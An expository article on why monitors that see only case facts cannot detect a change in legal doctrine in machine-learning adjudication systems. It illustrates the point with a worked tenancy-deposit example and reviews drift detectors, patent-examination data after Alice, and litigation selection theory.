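# Detecting a change in the law: concept drift and covariate shift in automated adjudication

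## Facts, outcomes and the rule that links them

Automated adjudication is the use of software to decide legal cases or predict how a court would decide them. When the software uses machine learning, a training procedure fits a statistical model to the facts and results of thousands of past cases until the model can produce the result from the facts. Nobody writes the legal rule into the model, so the rule the judges applied enters it only through the pattern in their decisions. When a higher court overrules a precedent or a legislature amends a statute, the right answers for new cases change, but the model keeps producing the old ones until someone notices. Machine-learning researchers study such changes, which they call concept drift, mostly in fields other than law, and they have built many detectors. Whether any of these detectors would catch a change in the law depends on what it measures.

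*Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Ovcharov, 2026) gives a fair picture of what such a model has to learn from. The study used about 428,000 civil and commercial decisions from Ukraine's public register of judgments. The model's only task was to predict the outcome of each case from the part of the judgment that sets out the facts. Ovcharov extracted the outcomes from the operative part and classed each as claim granted, granted in part, or dismissed.

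A tribunal that used a model like this would probably not let it decide every case. A common safeguard is to have the system reject inputs unlike its training data, or hand them to a person. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes this safeguard for image classifiers and self-driving cars. In a tenancy tribunal, the model would decide routine claims, and a judge would decide a dispute over a houseboat mooring. This helps with unusual cases, but a change in the law can take effect without any unusual cases coming in. A short proof can show that a check on the facts alone may then have nothing to detect.

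### What can change in a docket

X denotes the facts of a case as the system receives them, and Y denotes the legally correct decision under the governing law, which is the version of the rule that applies to that case. The governing law may differ from the law in force today. For example, a dispute over a tenancy from 2023 can fall under the statute as it stood in 2023. The label is the outcome in the court's records. Labels mostly match Y, but judges err, and an appeal may take a year to correct the error.

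The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of every combination of facts and correct outcome. It factors into two parts:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) is the mix of incoming cases. P(Y|X), which represents the legal rule, is the probability that a given outcome is correct for a given set of facts. It is seldom exactly zero or one because files are incomplete. Two claims can look identical on the form but differ in something that only came out at the hearing. There are four kinds of change to distinguish.

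- Covariate shift: P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. A university opens a new campus and claims about shared student flats double, under the same deposit rules as before.
- Concept drift: P(Y|X) changes. A higher court rules that a landlord who misses a deadline loses his deductions, so a claim that the landlord used to win now goes to the tenant.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Landlords start to settle half of the claims they would lose, whatever the facts, and tenants win a smaller share of the claims that still reach a decision.
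- Mixed drift: P(X) and P(Y|X) change together. The legislature amends the deposit statute, and tenants who had no case before begin to file.

Label shift, a change in P(Y), is hard to separate from a change in P(Y|X). The joint distribution factors as both P(X) P(Y|X) and P(Y) P(X|Y), and Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) point out in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* that a change in any one of these four distributions forces a change in at least one other. Suppose tenants would win 10% of a certain kind of claim, but landlords settle half of the cases they would lose. Of every 100 claims, 95 are then decided, and tenants win 5 of those, or a little over 5%. P(Y|X) has changed among the decided cases, even though no court has changed how it decides them.

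A change in P(Y|X) does not prove that the law has changed. Bayram and colleagues also discuss hidden context, a change in something that the data do not record. For example, if landlords in general began to keep worse receipts, and the claim form had no field for receipts, tenants would win more often on the same X. Doctrinal change, meaning a change in the legal rule that courts apply, is one of several causes of concept drift, so anyone who detects concept drift still has to find out whether doctrinal change caused it.

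### Rival meanings of the same words

The usage of "concept drift" above is narrower than that in much of the literature. In *Characterizing Concept Drift*, Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) define a concept as the whole joint distribution P(X,Y), so any change in it counts as concept drift, even if only the mix of cases changes. They call a change in P(Y|X) class drift, and their example is a change in tax law that alters which taxpayers count as compliant. Other authors call it real drift and contrast it with virtual drift, a change in the inputs. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues tried to tidy up the terminology by proposing "dataset shift" as the umbrella term for covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept shift. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) follows that scheme. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) also sets it out,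 but adopts the wide sense of concept drift because so many publications do. "Prior probability shift" has two meanings as well. Bayram and colleagues use it for a change in P(Y), while Webb and colleagues list it as another name for class drift.

The terminology matters beyond specialists because tools are also labelled with it. Werner, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Computational Performance Engineering for Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection*, review detectors that need no labels. Calling them "concept drift detectors" is reasonable if a concept is the joint distribution of facts and outcomes. But a court administrator who acquires one to detect an overruling may get a tool that never uses outcomes.

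"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) is also used inconsistently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) applies it to test data whenever P(X,Y) differs from training, and uses "concept shift" largely for new classes, as when a classifier trained on cats and dogs is shown a fox. In *COOkeD* (2025), only new classes make an input OOD, so a known class in an unfamiliar style still counts as in-distribution. A month of deposit claims after a rule change is therefore OOD under the first definition but in-distribution under the second. From here on, "concept drift" means only a change in P(Y|X), and "OOD" refers only to scores for single inputs.

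Ovcharov reports that models trained on decisions from 2008–2013 lose between 11 and 27 points of macro-F1 (a score out of 100 that gives each outcome equal weight) on decisions from 2022–2026. He attributes the loss to "temporal concept drift", using the term in the looser sense of any divergence over time. He lists new statutes and evolving judicial practice among the causes, but also the war, which altered the cases themselves, so this is mixed drift in the terms used here.

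His figures allow a rough split. One general-purpose model falls from 67.2 on its own period to 46.9 on wartime decisions. The same model trained on wartime decisions reaches only 60.3 on them, so about 7 of the 20 lost points seem to reflect harder cases and about 13 the age of the training data. Stranger still, the wartime version scores 69.3 on the pre-war decisions, better than the version that trained on them. Had the war years mostly reversed the outcome on familiar facts, it ought to have done badly there. Ovcharov's explanation is that new law tends to add to old law without abolishing it. If he is right, his drop is a poor guide to what an overruling does to a model. (A simple word-frequency classifier also beat all his neural models within each period, which is a reason not to lean on the exact numbers.)

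### Scoring one case, comparing two samples

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector uses only the facts of a case. It takes one input x and computes a score S(x) for how unlike the training data it is. If the score passes a threshold, the case goes to a human. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) covers only covariate shift and new classes, because these act directly on the input distribution.

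A shift test takes two samples, such as last year's claims and this month's, and tests the hypothesis that both come from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, reduce each input to a few numbers and then compare the two sets with a standard statistical test. In their image experiments, using the output of an already trained classifier as the reduction worked best. They note that the method tests the batch as a whole and cannot determine whether an individual input is in or out of distribution.

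A batch can shift even when every item in it is ordinary. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, simulated this with 130,486 retinal images by changing the proportions of patient groups that were all present in the original data. No single image was atypical, so outlier detection was the wrong tool. A shift test caught a change in image quality every time with samples of 1,000, but needed more than 30,000 images to detect a change in the patients' sex ratio. In a tribunal, if late-paperwork claims rose from a fifth of the docket to two fifths, an OOD detector would treat each one as familiar, but a shift test would have a good chance of flagging that month's claims.

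Both are input monitors, meaning checks that someone can compute without knowing an outcome. The model's confidence in its answers and the proportion of claims it awards to tenants are also input monitors, because the model derives its answers from the facts.

### How legal rules change

The clearest form of doctrinal change is an overruling. In 2018, Mississippi banned most abortions after fifteen weeks of pregnancy. Under *Roe v. Wade* (1973) and *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), a state could not ban abortion before viability, the point at which a fetus can survive outside the womb. Fifteen weeks is well before viability, so a federal district court blocked the law and a court of appeals agreed. On 24 June 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the Supreme Court overruled both precedents and upheld the ban. The statute and the dispute had not changed. A model trained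 on three decades of challenges to pre-viability bans would very likely have predicted that Mississippi would lose.

In the drift literature this is abrupt drift, in which one concept replaces another at a point in time. Other forms of doctrinal change fit the standard categories less neatly. When a higher court announces a new test, the old one ends on a definite day, but lower courts may take years to work out what the new one requires, so an abrupt change is followed by a slow one.

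Although a statutory amendment commences on a set date, its effect on a court's cases is often gradual, because transitional provisions keep older disputes under the older text. For a while the court decides cases under both versions, with a growing share under the new one. This is close to what Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, call gradual drift, a period in which samples come from the old and the new distribution with different probabilities. They reserve "incremental" for a smooth change in the distribution itself, which better describes courts reading a phrase such as "good faith" a little more narrowly each year. Researchers disagree over whether the two are distinct, and "gradual" can cover both here.

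An overruled rule can also return. In December 2017 the US National Labor Relations Board overruled its own 2015 test for when two companies jointly employ a worker. In February 2018 it vacated that decision, and the 2015 test applied again. A system retrained in January to follow the December decision would have been applying the wrong test by March. This is recurring drift, and the interruption was short enough to be close to what Webb and colleagues call a blip.

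*NitiBench+* (2026) counts how many court decisions cite statutes that have since changed. It covers 156,650 decisions from four Thai courts and compares the text of each cited section on the day of the decision with the text on 1 September 2026. In 79,394 of the decisions, or 50.7%, at least some of the cited law had changed or disappeared. An amendment may not affect the result of a case, so the count shows how many decisions are exposed to statutory change, not how many would now come out differently. It also excludes changes that courts make to the law without any new text.

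### The deposit docket

In an invented example, a tribunal receives 1,000 claims a month from tenants who want their deposits back. The law lets a landlord deduct the cost of damage if he sends the tenant an itemised list by a deadline. In 200 of these claims, the landlord sent the list late but in good faith. Courts used to excuse this, and tenants won only 10% of those 200 claims. Then a higher court rules that a landlord who sends the list late loses the deductions, whatever his intentions, and from that day tenants should win 90% of such claims. The ruling applies to every pending claim, and at first the mix of claims does not change.

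The model learned from the old decisions and predicts a win for the landlord in all 200. On the other 800 claims, where the ruling changes nothing, tenants win half and the model gets 10% wrong.

| Claims per month | Tenant should win, before | Tenant should win, after | Model errors, before | Model errors, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with a late list, in good faith | 20 | 180 | 20 | 180 |
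| 800 others | 400 | 400 | 80 | 80 |
| All 1,000 | 420 | 580 | 100 | 260 |

Total error rises from 10% to 26%, and the correct rate of tenant wins from 42% to 58%. In Webb and colleagues' terms, this is pure class drift, because P(X) has not changed, and also subconcept drift, because P(Y|X) has changed for only part of the range of facts. All of the added error falls on one fifth of the docket, where the model is now wrong nine times out of ten.

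P(X|Y) has changed along with P(Y), so this is not label shift. Late-list claims made up 20 of the 420 that tenants should win, about 5%, and now make up 180 of 580, or 31%. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), which concerns methods for estimating how common each class is in an unlabelled batch, lists the same pattern under concept shift, where P(X) stays fixed while P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) all change. The paper describes this as the hardest type of shift for such methods and reports no known method designed to counter it. A tribunal that noticed the rise in tenant wins and applied a standard label shift correction would be correcting for the wrong kind of shift.

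The human safeguard does not help either. The tribunal has handled 200 late-list claims every month for years, so they are familiar, and the system sends none of them to a judge.

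## Why monitors that see only the facts miss a change in the rule

The tribunal in the example could also track the model's confidence, train several models and compare their answers, or test each month's claims against last year's. None of these would detect the ruling on late lists, because they are all input monitors and the ruling did not change the inputs.

### The proof

A monitor computes a number T from a batch of n claims, X₁ to Xₙ, such as all the claims in a month, and raises an alarm if T passes a threshold. It may also use the deployed model, the training data and any outcomes from before the ruling, since the ruling changes none of these.

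1. Whether the monitor raises an alarm depends only on the batch. Some possible batches trigger it and the rest do not. Let B be the set of batches that do.
2. The probability of an alarm is therefore the probability that the month's claims fall in B.
3. That probability depends only on the distribution of X₁ to Xₙ, which is the same before and after the ruling.
4. So P(alarm after the ruling) = P(alarm before the ruling).

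An alarm counts as a false alarm before the ruling and as a detection after it, so the monitor's chance of detecting the ruling equals its false alarm rate. If the monitor uses random numbers, the same reasoning applies to each possible draw.

Suppose the tribunal runs a monthly test with a false alarm rate of 5%. In the month after the ruling, the test still has a 5% chance of raising an alarm. If the months are independent, it has a 46% chance of raising at least one within a year, and someone might then think it had detected the ruling. But the chance would have been the same if the higher court had never heard the case. Making the test more sensitive raises the chance of an alarm by the same amount with or without the ruling.

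Researchers who build such tools often acknowledge this limit. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) present a method for very large datasets at American Express and note that without labels one can detect only drift in which P(X) changes. Hinder and colleagues define the two kinds of change in terms of time. Covariate shift means that X depends on the date. Concept drift means that Y still depends on the date once X is known, and checking for that requires some values of Y.

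### What the proof assumes

The model has to not learn from new outcomes. If the tribunal retrains it every month on new decisions, the model learns from decisions that follow the ruling, and its predictions can change even though the claims have not.

The proof also requires that the monitor have no labels from after the change. This rules out official outcomes, as well as counts of successful appeals and of judges' overrides of the model, because those counts also depend on how people decided cases under the new rule. A monitor that uses any of this data is not an input monitor, and the proof does not apply to it.

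Finally, P(X) must not change, where X is everything the monitor reads. If tenants begin to quote the new ruling in their statements, the text of the claims has changed even if the tenancies have not. The distribution of the whole batch must also stay the same. Late-list claims could remain a fifth of the docket on average but start to arrive in clusters, with 50 one month and 350 the next. Each claim on its own would have the same distribution as before, but a monitor that tracked monthly variation could detect the change.

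None of the assumptions concern the model's size or quality, so a better model of the old rule gives the monitor no more information about whether the rule has changed.

### When the mix of claims moves a little

P(X) never stays exactly the same in practice, so it matters whether the result collapses as soon as it moves. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, gives a version that degrades gradually. It uses the total variation distance δ between the two distributions of a batch, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. For any monitor that works only from scores of the inputs,

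balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + δ)

where balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the rate of correctly staying silent. The bound combines two standard facts. The best possible test between two distributions has a balanced accuracy of exactly ½ (1 + δ), by a result known as Le Cam's lemma. And computing a score from the data can only bring two distributions closer together, never push them apart. With δ = 0 the monitor is at ½, the same as tossing a coin.

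Suppose late-list claims rise from 200 a month to an average of 210, and nothing else about the inputs changes. For a batch of 1,000 independent claims, δ is then about 0.3, so no input monitor can exceed a balanced accuracy of about 65%. Even a monitor that reached this limit would only be detecting the increase in late lists, and it would detect that increase equally well if there had been no ruling.

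Sanderink extends the bound to monitors that accumulate evidence over many dates, provided that δ then measures the change in the whole sequence of inputs. Waiting longer does not help if the sequence has the same distribution whether or not the rule changes. As Sanderink acknowledges, the basic impossibility is not new. Researchers on data streams have long distinguished between drift that is detectable in unlabelled data and drift that is not.

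### What each monitor computes

Input monitors differ a good deal in how they work, and some look at first as though they ought to escape the proof.

Density and distance scores are the most direct monitors that use only the facts. A density score is −log p̂(x), where p̂ is a probability model fitted to the training claims, so rare kinds of claim score high. A distance score measures how far a claim lies from the training data, for example from its tenth-nearest training claim. One training claim in five had a late list, so a new claim with a late list scores low on both. The ruling does not change the claim's density or its neighbours, so both scores stay low afterwards.

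For whole batches, banks often use the population stability index (PSI). It sorts cases into bins and adds up, over the bins,

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

With one bin for late-list claims and one for the rest, the shares on the docket are 20% and 80% both before and after the ruling, so the PSI is zero. If late-list claims doubled to 40%, the PSI would be about 0.2, which *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives as the common industry threshold for an alarm. Tan and colleagues instead split the training data, a reference period and the new data into small batches, measure how far each training batch lies from a reference batch and from a new batch, and test whether the two distances differ on average. On the deposit docket, the average distances would not differ.

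Confidence scores depend on the model as well as the claim. A classifier gives each outcome a raw score z, and the softmax function converts these scores to probabilities by dividing each exp(z) by the sum of exp(z) over all outcomes. The confidence is the largest probability. Suppose the model gives a late-list claim a raw score of 2.2 for the landlord and 0 for the tenant. Its confidence in the landlord is then 90%, which was about right under the old rule. The ruling does not change the raw scores, so the confidence is still 90%. The energy score, which many OOD detectors use, is minus the logarithm of the same sum of exponentials, so it also stays the same, at −2.3.

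An ensemble is a set of models that differ in their random starting point or in the part of the training data they use. The monitor measures how often they disagree, on the theory that they will agree where the training data settled the question. The training data settled the question of late lists in the landlord's favour, and every model learned this, so they still agree after the rule changes, though all of them are now wrong. Solozobov suggests that concept drift may surface as disagreement between models, but the study did not test such a monitor. If the models are fixed and P(X) is unchanged, the proof shows that their disagreement cannot reveal the change. If one of the models trains on recent decisions, disagreement can reveal it, but only because those decisions supply new labels.

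The distribution of predictions is the share of claims that the model awards to each side. If the model's 80 errors on the 800 other claims fall equally on tenants and landlords, it predicts 400 tenant wins a month, none of them on a late list. That is 40% of the docket both before and after the ruling.

Even a second model trained to predict the first model's errors can miss a change in the rule. Sanderink studies monitors of this type. The second model learns from mistakes made under the old rule, so its average prediction may not match the error rate under the new one. On the docket, it would have learned an error rate of 10% for both late-list claims and the rest, and it would still predict 10% after the true rate had risen to 26%.

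### Estimating the new share of tenant wins

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proposes a method for estimating the distribution of outcomes from a classifier's predictions. It relies on the classifier's mistakes following a pattern. If we know how often the classifier predicts a tenant win when the tenant should win, and how often it does so when the landlord should win, we can work back from the share of predicted tenant wins to the share of cases the tenant should win. The method is called black-box shift estimation because it needs only the classifier's predictions, not knowledge of its internal workings.

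These are the average monthly counts on the deposit docket:

| Correct outcome | Predicted tenant, before | Predicted landlord, before | Predicted tenant, after | Predicted landlord, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant wins | 360 | 60 | 360 | 220 |
| Landlord wins | 40 | 540 | 40 | 380 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 400 | 600 |

The tribunal estimates the two rates from old decisions. The model predicted a tenant win in 360 of the 420 claims that tenants should have won, or 85.7%, and in 40 of the 580 that landlords should have won, or 6.9%. If q is the share that tenants should win this month, the predicted share ought to be

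0.857 q + 0.069 (1 − q)

The observed share is 0.40, and solving for q gives 0.42, which is exactly right before the ruling. After the ruling, the observed share is still 0.40, so the estimate is still 0.42, but the correct figure is 0.58. The method's label-shift test checks whether the distribution of predictions has changed. It hasn't, so the test is no more likely to raise an alarm than its usual false-alarm rate.

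The algebra is correct, but it uses the two rates from the old decisions. That is valid under label shift, which assumes that P(X|Y) stays fixed, but the ruling has changed P(X|Y). It has added 160 late-list claims to those that tenants should win, and the model gets all of them wrong. The share of deserved tenant wins that the model predicts correctly has therefore dropped from 85.7% to 62.1% (360 of 580). The equation would give 0.58 with the new rates, but the tribunal would need new outcomes to calculate those rates.

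### Facts as causes

The argument also has a causal version. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, assume that when X causes Y, the distribution of X and the mechanism that turns X into Y give no information about each other. They apply this to semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled examples to labelled ones to try to improve a classifier. Unlabelled examples improve one's knowledge of P(X), but if X causes Y, that knowledge gives no information about P(Y|X), so the extra examples should not help. They may help when the task is to infer a cause from its effects. For example, the digit that a person means to write causes the shape on the paper, so clusters among unlabelled shapes can help to separate a 3 from an 8.

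In a legal claim, the facts are mostly the cause and the decision is the effect. Landlords sent their lists late because of a holiday or a slow quote from a builder, months before the higher court ruled. The court then applied a rule to those facts. The number of late lists has no bearing on whether the court will keep excusing lateness.

This goes further than the proof, which assumes that P(X) has not changed. Under the causal assumption, P(X) can change for unrelated reasons and still carry no information about the rule. When a new campus doubles the number of claims about student flats, an input monitor may well raise an alarm, but the tribunal will learn nothing from it about late lists.

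But the independence assumption can fail in law. Landlords who hear of the ruling may start to send their lists on time, so that the rule begins to affect the facts. The outcome can also affect the recorded facts, because a judge usually writes the facts section of a judgment knowing how the case came out and may dwell on whatever supports the result. Ovcharov's models of Ukrainian decisions use these sections, so the outcome may have shaped some of their inputs. A monitor that uses a claim form from before the hearing avoids this problem.

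### Experiments without labels

Solozobov tested input monitors on 1,370,742 loans from Lending Club, an American lending platform. A simple classifier, trained on loans from 2008, predicted whether a borrower would default, which a lender may not know for one to three years. Over the ten years to 2018, four monitors tracked the PSI of the classifier's scores, the PSI of six features such as income and interest rate, the uncertainty of the predictions, and the distribution of confidence.

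To imitate pure concept drift, Solozobov left the features unchanged and flipped the recorded outcomes of some loans, rising from 3% in 2009 to 25% from 2013 on. In every year, all four measures were identical to those for the original data. In another pair of runs, Solozobov added noise to three features, and in one run also flipped up to 20% of the outcomes. The measures changed when noise was added, but flipping the outcomes again did not affect them.

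The monitors never read the outcomes, so changing the outcomes could not have affected them. These zeros are therefore not a discovery about lending. Solozobov calls the result a structural verification, since it confirms that no information about outcomes had leaked into the monitors by accident. Neither this result nor the matching one that Solozobov reports for a set of online fraud data is independent evidence for the proof.

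In the untouched data, borrowers and lending standards changed so much after 2008 that the combined alarm reached its "critical" level in 2011 and stayed there. In 2013 it was critical with or without the noise, and with or without the flipped outcomes, so a lender could not have used it to tell whether the relation between features and default had changed. In principle, a tribunal could have the same problem with a model it left in place for a decade, although regular retraining would reset the comparison.

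Sanderink ran the same kind of check on small photographs. With 10,000 images, pooled scores separated corrupted from clean batches with an AUROC of 0.955. (AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a changed batch higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance.) When only the labels changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.500, as it must be for a monitor that sees only the images.

Sanderink's main application concerns a model that ranks up to 100 American shares by expected return. Between 2016 and 2025, there were periods when the model's rankings stopped working, and the inputs were not held fixed. Pooled predictions of error identified the bad days with an AUROC of only about 0.55. An index based mainly on how recent rankings had turned out reached 0.72, even though it had to wait 20 trading days for each result. This is a simulation on historical data for one group of shares, and the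 model failed the accuracy threshold that Sanderink had set in advance for the final period. Still, it suggests that the limit matters outside constructed examples.

Lukats and colleagues (2024) benchmarked detectors that use no labels. According to Solozobov, they found that such detectors cannot pick up a change in P(Y|X) unless a covariate shift accompanies it.

### Methods that claim to track concept drift

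Some researchers claim to detect concept drift without labels. In *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) say that their method, Margin Density Drift Detection (MD3), can "vicariously track changes to P(Y|X)". MD3 monitors only the region near a classifier's decision boundary, on the premise that the classifier is most likely to go wrong there.

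For a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a boundary w·x + b = 0, the region is the margin |w·x + b| ≤ 1. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, it consists of the inputs for which the two probabilities differ by less than a set amount, typically 0.5. The margin density is the share of inputs inside the region. MD3 updates it with each new input as a moving average:

new density = λ × old density + (1 − λ) × S

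S is 1 if the input lies in the margin and 0 if it does not, and λ, slightly below 1, sets how slowly older inputs lose weight in the average. MD3 needs no labels to flag possible drift, which it does when the density moves more than a chosen number of standard deviations above or below its normal value. To confirm the drift, it requests the true labels of the next batch, and it retrains the classifier only if accuracy has dropped.

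Sethi and Kantardzic tested MD3 on six standard datasets. Halfway through each, they took one class and swapped values among the quarter of the features that mattered most for the classification. On census data this cut the classifier's accuracy from 85% to 59%. MD3 caught the change in all six datasets, with one false alarm in total. But swapping the features of one class changes P(X), and a detector that looked only at the features also caught all six, with six false alarms. When Sethi and Kantardzic swapped unimportant features instead, which barely affected accuracy, the features-only detector raised twelve more false alarms and MD3 raised none.

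The experiments support the claim that MD3 is good at distinguishing changes in the inputs that harm the classifier from changes that do not, which is narrower than the claim that it tracks P(Y|X). This avoids a lot of unnecessary checking. On a stream of emails, MD3 helped a spam filter reach 87% accuracy and needed labels for only 19% of the emails. Accuracy was 91% with a detector that had every label and 58% for a filter that never updated. Spam suits the method because spammers have to change their emails, and therefore the inputs, to get past a filter.

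MD3 can miss even a large change in the inputs if the change happens away from the margin. When all the features shifted at once in an artificial example by Sethi and Kantardzic, the support vector machine's error rate rose by 50 percentage points, but the margin density moved by only 0.05. They regard such cases as rare in practice and better left to other detectors. They also criticise feature-based monitors for missing cases in which P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not, but MD3 misses these too. On the deposit docket, the model gives late-list claims probabilities of 90% and 10%, a difference of 80 points that puts them well outside the margin. MD3 would therefore never signal drift or trigger a request for the labels that would have exposed it.

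*STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) uses two models, a teacher and a student. The teacher makes the decisions and learns from labelled data in the usual way. The student learns from the same inputs, but its targets are the teacher's answers instead of the true ones. Once both are in use, STUDD records how often the student fails to match the teacher and feeds these failures into a standard test for a rising error rate. The test is meant to detect drift that makes the two models disagree more often. This can happen when inputs move into regions that the training data hardly covered, because the student had few examples of the teacher's answers there.

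Cerqueira and colleagues ranked ten approaches by predictive performance on each of 19 data streams. STUDD had an average rank of 6.97, where 1 is best, compared with 7.82 for a model that never updated and 4.34 for a detector with immediate access to all labels. But STUDD used fewer labels than any approach except never updating. One of its best results was on a stream of insect measurements with an artificial abrupt change in the features. STUDD and the detector with all labels both scored 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, while the model that never updated scored 0.56. On a stream of bicycle rentals, STUDD raised no alarm and scored 0.02, compared with 0.31 for the detector with all labels.

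Cerqueira and colleagues say that without labels they can monitor only p(X). The teacher and student models are both fixed until an alarm, so their disagreement depends only on the inputs. On the docket, the student has learned that the teacher always decides for the landlord when a list is late. After the ruling, the teacher still decides these claims for the landlord, and the student still matches it on all 200 claims.

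## When the facts change along with the law

The proof that input monitors cannot detect a change in the rule holds only while P(X) stays the same, and P(X) can change when people react to a ruling. After the ruling on late lists, tenants who had given up on their deposits may file claims, and landlords who would have fought may pay. The change in the law then changes the mix of claims, which an input monitor could detect. How useful this is depends on how quickly people react and whether the effect looks different from other changes in the docket.

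### Patent applications already in the queue

A change in the law affects the facts of cases least when the cases have already been filed. On 19 June 2014, in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank International*, the US Supreme Court narrowed the kinds of invention eligible for a patent by holding that an abstract idea does not become eligible merely because an ordinary computer carries it out. At the time, the US Patent and Trademark Office had many applications that inventors had drafted before the ruling and no examiner had yet assessed.

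In *Adjusting to Alice*, Toole and Pairolero (2020) used this stock to measure the ruling's effect. Their outcome was whether the examiner's first decision on an application included a rejection under Section 101, the provision on eligible subject matter. They kept only applications filed before the ruling, because later applicants might have redrafted theirs in response. They then compared 33 technology classes in which patents had been challenged in court as abstract ideas with 382 classes that had no eligibility litigation.

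The share of first decisions with a Section 101 rejection rose from 21.11% to 28.34% in the affected classes and from 5.42% to 6.18% in the others. Using about a million applications, Toole and Pairolero estimate that *Alice* added 4.66 percentage points to the share in the affected classes, after adjusting for the examiner, the technology class, the month and the breadth of the patent claims. The effect on software for business methods was probably larger, since the affected classes also include elevators and earth drilling.

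The sample includes only applications filed before the ruling, so nobody wrote them with *Alice* in mind. The applications examined before the ruling may still have differed from those examined after it, because examiners may reach some kinds of application later than others. Toole and Pairolero compared how abstract the language was in the two groups. In the affected classes, their index averaged 0.02416 before the ruling and 0.02419 after it, a difference of about one four-hundredth of a standard deviation. A monitor tracking this index would have shown almost no change while the rejection rate rose by a third.

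This lasted only as long as there were applications from before the ruling left to examine. By December 2015, they accounted for about 45% of the rejections at this first stage. The rest went to applicants who could have known about *Alice* when they filed.

Examiners also disagreed more after the ruling. In the affected classes, the standard deviation of their individual rejection rates rose from roughly 30 to 35 percentage points. Part of this rise may be an artefact, because each examiner had fewer old applications left to decide, but a smaller increase remained when Toole and Pairolero stopped the data at the end of 2015. In January 2019 the office issued new guidance on eligibility, and rejections in the affected classes fell by an estimated 11.6 points, more than twice as much as they had risen after *Alice*. Like the *Alice* sample, this one contained only applications filed before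 the change, but the estimate adjusts for fewer of their features.

### Which disputes reach a decision

A patent applicant has to go through the examiner to get a patent, but the parties to a lawsuit can settle. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that disputes that go to trial are therefore not a random sample of all disputes. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, describe Priest and Klein's model as follows.

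1. Each dispute has a position y on a line, which measures how far the defendant's conduct departed from what the law requires. The legal standard is a point y\* on the same line. The plaintiff wins at trial if y is at or above y\*.
2. Both parties know y\*, but neither knows y exactly. Each estimates it with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is σ.
3. From these estimates, the plaintiff calculates a probability Pp that the plaintiff will win, and the defendant calculates a probability Pd of the same event.
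4. The parties go to trial if Pp − Pd > (C − S)/J. C is their combined cost of a trial, S their combined cost of settling, and J the sum at stake. Otherwise there is an amount that both prefer to a trial, and they settle for it.

Suppose the defendant's estimate is one σ below the plaintiff's. If the plaintiff's estimate falls exactly on y\*, the plaintiff puts their chance of winning at 50% and the defendant puts it at 16%, a gap of 34 points. If the plaintiff's estimate is two σ below y\*, the two figures are about 2% and 0.1%, a gap of only 2 points. Priest and Klein put the threshold (C − S)/J at about a third, so the first dispute, just over the threshold, goes to trial and the second settles.

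Trials thus come mainly from disputes close to the standard. As the parties' estimates become more accurate, the disputes that still go to trial cluster around y\*, with about equal numbers on each side. Plaintiffs then win about half of them if both sides have the same amount at stake.

When a court moves y\*, disputes near the old standard become easy to predict and settle. Disputes near the new standard, which used to settle, now go to trial, and plaintiffs win about half of those too. The win rate may jump at first, because the parties to pending cases chose to fight under the old rule. It can then return towards its old level as people adjust, even though the new rule is still in force.

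On the deposit docket, tenants should win 180 of the 200 late-list claims each month after the ruling. Suppose landlords settle 178 of those 180. Tenants should then win 2 of the remaining 22, or 9%, which is close to the 10% they won under the old rule. If landlords settled one more, tenants would win less than 5% of decided claims, about half their share before the ruling, even though the ruling favoured them.

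The inputs, however, would have changed a great deal. Late-list claims would have fallen from 20% of decided claims to under 3%, and the PSI would be 0.38, nearly twice the usual alarm threshold. But suppose there had been no ruling, and a landlords' association had reminded its members of the deadline, preventing 178 late-list disputes a month. The tribunal would again decide 22 late-list claims, and tenants would win about 2 of them. One could tell the two situations apart from records of the settlements, but not from the facts or outcomes of the decided claims.

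In an automated tribunal, landlords might not settle late-list claims. They settle when they expect to lose, but if the model still excuses lateness and few tenants appeal, they have little reason to settle. The parties' behaviour then depends on the rule the model applies, and the docket may show little sign that the law has changed.

### Whether win rates still carry information

Priest and Klein concluded that nobody could infer a change in the law from win rates. Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, replied that selection weakens the effect of a legal change on the win rate but does not remove it. Priest and Klein's prediction of a 50% win rate is exact only in the limit where the parties estimate perfectly, and in that limit they would settle every case. Only about 1% of American cases reached trial, so Priest and Klein inferred that 99% settled and that American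 litigation was close to the limit. But judges dispose of many cases on motions before trial. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at about two thirds, and say that in other countries it is often 20% or lower.

They also criticise the threshold of one third, which Priest and Klein took from the share of the award that a plaintiff's lawyer usually receives. If the plaintiff pays that share whether or not the case settles, the fee adds nothing to the cost of going to trial.

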